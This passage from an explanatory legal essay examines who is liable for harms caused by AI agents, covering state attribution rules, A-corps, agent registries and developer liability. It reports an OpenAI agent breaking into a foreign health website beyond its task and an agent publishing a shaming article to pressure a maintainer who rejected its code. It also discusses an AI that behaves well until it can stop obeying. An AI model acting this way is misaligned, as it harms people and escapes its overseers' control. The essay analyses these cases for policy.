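International law doesn't clearly forbid ordinary peacetime spying. A foreign service that read unpublished health statistics might have broken Australian law without breaching any duty to Australia under international law. A company could face heavier legal consequences than a government for this act.

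The five hobbyists would have no immunity, and police could arrest them if their own country was willing to cooperate. They would have almost nothing to pay with, which also weakens their reason to be careful. Suppose an agent might cause a loss of *H*, its operator owns assets worth *A*, and a precaution would lower the chance of the loss by *d*. The precaution is worth *d* × *H* to everyone together, but to an operator who fears only a lawsuit it is worth

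*d* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*)

Suppose an operator with $50,000 in assets could cause $5 million in harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of that harm by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to society but $500 to the operator, who has only $50,000 to lose. The threat of prison can make up for this weak incentive when people intend harm, but it seldom reaches those who are merely careless. Compulsory insurance would do more to prevent careless harm, as it does for drivers, because an insurer with $5 million at stake has a reason to insist on the precaution.

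### When a company's act is a state's act

States often work through private firms, so international lawyers need rules for deciding when a firm's act counts as the state's. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international tribunals widely treat them as a statement of customary law, the rules that bind states through consistent practice. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

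Four of the other articles matter most for AI developers.

- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and local councils. Their conduct is always the state's, and tribunals have applied this to commercial acts as well.
- **Article 5** covers bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority. If a statute lets a company check travellers' passports with an AI system, those checks count as the state's conduct. The company's other business doesn't.
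- **Article 8** covers private people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct".
- **Article 11** covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that it had then become an act of the Iranian state.

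A state-owned company is a separate legal person, so its conduct is presumed not to be the state's unless it is exercising governmental authority. A World Trade Organization ruling, included in a United Nations collection of tribunal decisions, quotes the International Law Commission on this point.

Most disputes about private firms would depend on Article 8. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, so proving any one is enough. Control is the most disputed of the three because two international courts have defined it differently.

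In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the ICJ declined to hold the United States responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, a rebel army fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras and helped them choose targets, but Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels.

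In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only that the state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state must take part in planning and supervising the group's military operations, beyond financing and equipping it, but it need not have ordered each act. The judges wanted to stop states from using private individuals for work that officials could not lawfully do and then disowning them.

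The ICJ rejected this reasoning in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia and Montenegro. It held that a claimant must show that the state gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which violations occurred. It added that the Yugoslav tribunal had authority only over individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. Effective control is therefore the safer guide to what a claimant state must prove, though the International Law Commission left the degree of control to be judged case by case.

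### State money without state instructions

Suppose a government gives an AI company $500 million and lets it decide what to build. The company develops a hacking agent and uses it to break into a foreign power company. Articles 4 and 5 don't apply, because the AI company isn't a state organ and doesn't exercise public powers. Article 8 doesn't apply either, because the government gave no instructions and funding alone isn't control under either test. The United States gave the contras far more than money, and their acts still weren't attributed to it. The *Tadić* judges also said that financing was not enough. The break-in is therefore not the state's act unless the government later adopts it as its own.

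The two tests give different answers only when officials become more involved.

| What the government did | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied money and chips | No | No |
| Ordered the agent's development, but not its use | No | Probably not |
| Helped to plan and supervise the hacking programme, but did not choose this target | Probably not | Possibly |
| Ordered this break-in | Yes, through its instructions | Yes, through its instructions |

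The answer in the third row is only "possibly" because the *Tadić* test concerned soldiers under a military command, and a court might not treat a company the same way.

The second row shows how the initiator of a system can differ from the party responsible for its use. A government that ordered the agent is its initiator, but Article 8 concerns the break-in, which the company chose by itself. Conversely, a government might hire a company to attack a power grid with a model the company had built years earlier for other customers. That government would be responsible for the attack although it had no part in creating the model.

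AI agents add a difficulty because they may do things nobody instructed them to do. Under Article 7, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If a ministry ran an agent that broke into a foreign website during routine research, as OpenAI's did, the ministry could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions. But Article 7 applies to state organs and bodies with governmental authority, not to ordinary contractors. If a ministry told a contractor to collect public statistics and the contractor's agent hacked the site, the ministry could reply that it had never ordered a hack, and the claimant state would have to show that the ministry controlled that particular operation.

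### Knowing and failing to act

The American advisory on distillation accused the Chinese government only of probably knowing about it, which satisfies neither control test. But knowledge is central to a state's separate duty to prevent harm itself.

The ICJ described this duty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines. The court still found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In its 2007 genocide judgment, the court likewise did not attribute the massacres at Srebrenica to Serbia, but found that Serbia had broken its treaty duty to prevent genocide.

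This changes the position of the government that gave $500 million without instructions. Suppose its officials learned from the company's reports that the company's agents were attacking foreign networks, and kept paying. The break-ins would still not be the state's acts, but the state would have known about them and could have used its funding to press the company to stop. So even when funding doesn't prove that a state controlled a company, it can help prove that the state knew about the harm and could have intervened.

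It would be hard to blame the United States for the Medicare breach on this ground, because there is no sign that officials in Washington knew of it in June, and even OpenAI had apparently not noticed. A similar breach next year would be harder to excuse, because the American government now knows that such agents can attack foreign websites. The government would be expected to make reasonable efforts, though it would not have to guarantee that no agent misbehaves.

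Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included it among voluntary norms for cyberspace, which suggests that some states did not accept it as binding there. The International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm, but they concern activities with physical consequences, such as pollution. They might cover an AI system whose failure causes a flood in a neighboring country, but not one that steals files.

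### An agent that nobody claimed

Early in 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent went through his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, nobody claimed responsibility at first, and the agent kept working on the code-sharing site GitHub. Shambaugh's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes an agent "of unknown ownership" that tried to shame him into accepting its code.

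In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator rotated between models from several providers. The operator claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

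A lineage test would have been almost useless here, and no single provider would have seen all of the agent's work. The accounts were a better lead. An American court can order an internet service to reveal who holds an account, but few people would pay a lawyer to pursue one insulting article.

The operator's account is hard to check, and it is the version most favorable to the operator. Even if it is true, the operator chose to let an agent publish articles about real people without reading them. That choice is a good reason to hold the operator responsible for the result, much as the owner of an unattended machine may have to pay for the damage it does.

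### Identifying which AI acted

Arbel and colleagues argue that courts cannot hold anyone accountable for an AI's act until they can establish which AI did it. Finding the human behind the act, as in Shambaugh's case, will often not be enough, because that person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, or may have been careful but unable to foresee what the agent would do. If a supermarket employee goes on a killing spree, a court can punish both the employee and any manager who was at fault, but if an AI agent causes harm, it can punish only the people at fault.

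To influence an agent directly, a penalty has to fall on whatever has the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever either of them misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. A court should punish them separately in the first case and together in the second. It is hard to know which case applies to AI agents, because an agent can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and disappear within minutes.

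Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity for agents, the A-corp, to avoid having to answer that question. The AI in charge of an A-corp holds a master key and gives other AIs limited permissions, such as inspecting network settings or spending up to $100. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from the money it needs to buy computing. Its managers therefore have a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share their goals, and A-corps that choose badly go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent aims.

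They would create a public register of A-corps, so that a bank could check an agent's permissions in a fraction of a second. The bank would learn which A-corp it was dealing with, but not necessarily the owner's name, which would be disclosed only if an investigation required it. They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's registration before it hits them, some agents will lie, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are serving. The law would therefore eventually have to require agents to register and businesses to check.

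One objection is that the scheme treats software as if it had fears and desires. Arbel and colleagues answer that the scheme only requires an agent to adjust its behaviour when an action becomes more costly, which goal-directed systems already do. Another objection is that AIs might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that voters could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

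The most serious objection is that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop obeying, and that an A-corp would meanwhile give it money. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could watch and confiscate this money, that AIs with a lawful way to prosper would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profit from. These replies are plausible for an AI whose long-term plans depend on its assets, but they do little about one that could achieve its goal with a single destructive act, because it would no longer need the money by the time a court took it. Such an AI resembles the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom no threat deters.

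Like the hobbyists, an A-corp could also be unable to pay for the harm it caused. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, so an A-corp with $50,000 that caused a $5 million loss would leave its victims almost uncompensated. They would let courts hold the owners personally liable if an A-corp had too little capital or the owners had mixed its money with their own, and would accept broader liability if that proved necessary. They also concede that an owner could withdraw an A-corp's money as dividends, which would weaken its AIs' reason to be careful. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because, in LoPucki's view, they would be useful mostly for crime.

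### Identifiers and registers for agents

A simpler measure would give each agent an identifier without making it a legal person. Hadfield proposes a registration and identification system for autonomous agents alongside the register of advanced models, and points out that governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices. A government could also quickly stop a model's sale by suspending its registration, and a similar rule could apply to agents.

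Engineers are already building some of what such a system would need. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that the digital identities of programs, agents and devices outnumber those of people in large organisations by more than 80 to 1. Under a protocol that Google published in 2025, an agent presents an "agent card", a file that describes its abilities and how other agents can connect to it. A decentralised identifier lets an agent prove its identity without a central register. The American standards agency NIST began a project on agent identity and authorisation in 2026.

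These tools were mostly designed to help agents work together, and they don't by themselves show who must pay if something goes wrong. An agent card, for example, lists what an agent can do. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that when one agent delegates a task to another under Google's protocol, no verifiable record shows who is accountable for it. To show that, an identifier would have to lead to a legally responsible person or company, perhaps through a register that only courts and police could search.

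If GitHub had required this, Shambaugh could have found the operator of MJ Rathbun with a court order, or GitHub could have passed on a complaint. But GitHub would first have had to notice that the account belonged to an agent, and an operator who wanted to hide could have registered it as a person. In the Medicare case, with an identifier in the server's records, Australia would have known whom to call in June if someone had looked. Identifiers are most useful against operators who are careless but not trying to hide.

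### A small actor with a large actor's model

Suppose the five bank robbers with the fine-tuned model steal $2 million and have $50,000 left when the police arrest them. They modified the model, operated it and intended the theft, so they should answer for it first. The bank is still missing $1.95 million, and the model's developer may be the only other party with that much money.

The best reason to make the developer pay is that it decided to publish the weights and could have first tested how well the model attacks software. If developers never pay for misuse, they have less reason to run such tests or act on the results. But the developer could not watch or stop the robbers, and courts don't usually make a telephone company pay for frauds committed over its lines. Automatic liability would also be hardest on universities and non-profit groups that publish models, since a single lawsuit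 that a large company might survive could ruin them.

Liability should depend partly on how much difference the model made. One measure is the share of the risk that it added:

share = (chance of success with the model − chance without it) ÷ chance with the model

If the robbers had a 20% chance of succeeding with the model and would have had a 5% chance with none, the model accounts for three quarters of the risk. The developer might object that its share is zero, because the robbers could have used a rival's equally good published model and had the same 20% chance. But the rival could say the same, and then neither would be responsible for a risk they had jointly raised from 5% to 20%. A court should compare the robbers' chances with what they would have been without any such published model, and then consider how carefully each developer behaved.

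A developer can contribute to a risk without being at fault. If it tested its model thoroughly and found little hacking ability, it acted reasonably, even if someone later trained that ability into the model. Its conduct is much harder to defend if it published the weights knowing that the model could produce working attacks.

The party that should share responsibility with the operator also depends on how the operator got the model.

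| How the small actor got the ability | Who else should answer |
|---|---|
| Paid to use a model on the developer's servers | The developer, if it ignored clear signs of misuse in its records |
| Fine-tuned published weights | The developer, if it released them despite serious known dangers |
| Downloaded a version that a third party had altered | The third party, if it made the model more dangerous and could foresee the misuse |
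| Used stolen weights | The thief, and the developer if its security was poor |

The case in the third row is already realistic. Arbel and colleagues cite a public copy of an OpenAI open-weight model from which members of the public had removed most safeguards. Posting such a copy for research is different from advertising it to criminals, but in either case the person responsible may be someone with an online nickname and no money, so responsibility may again fall on someone who can't pay.

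A legislature could separate compensation from blame. It might protect developers that meet independently checked safety standards from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, while leaving them fully liable for what their own internal agents do, as in the Medicare breach. Large developers would then pay into a fund for victims. A 0.1% levy on a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would raise $10 million, enough to cover five losses the size of the bank's. Similarly, Britain's motor insurers jointly pay people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. An AI fund on that model could compensate a victim even if the police never found the operator.
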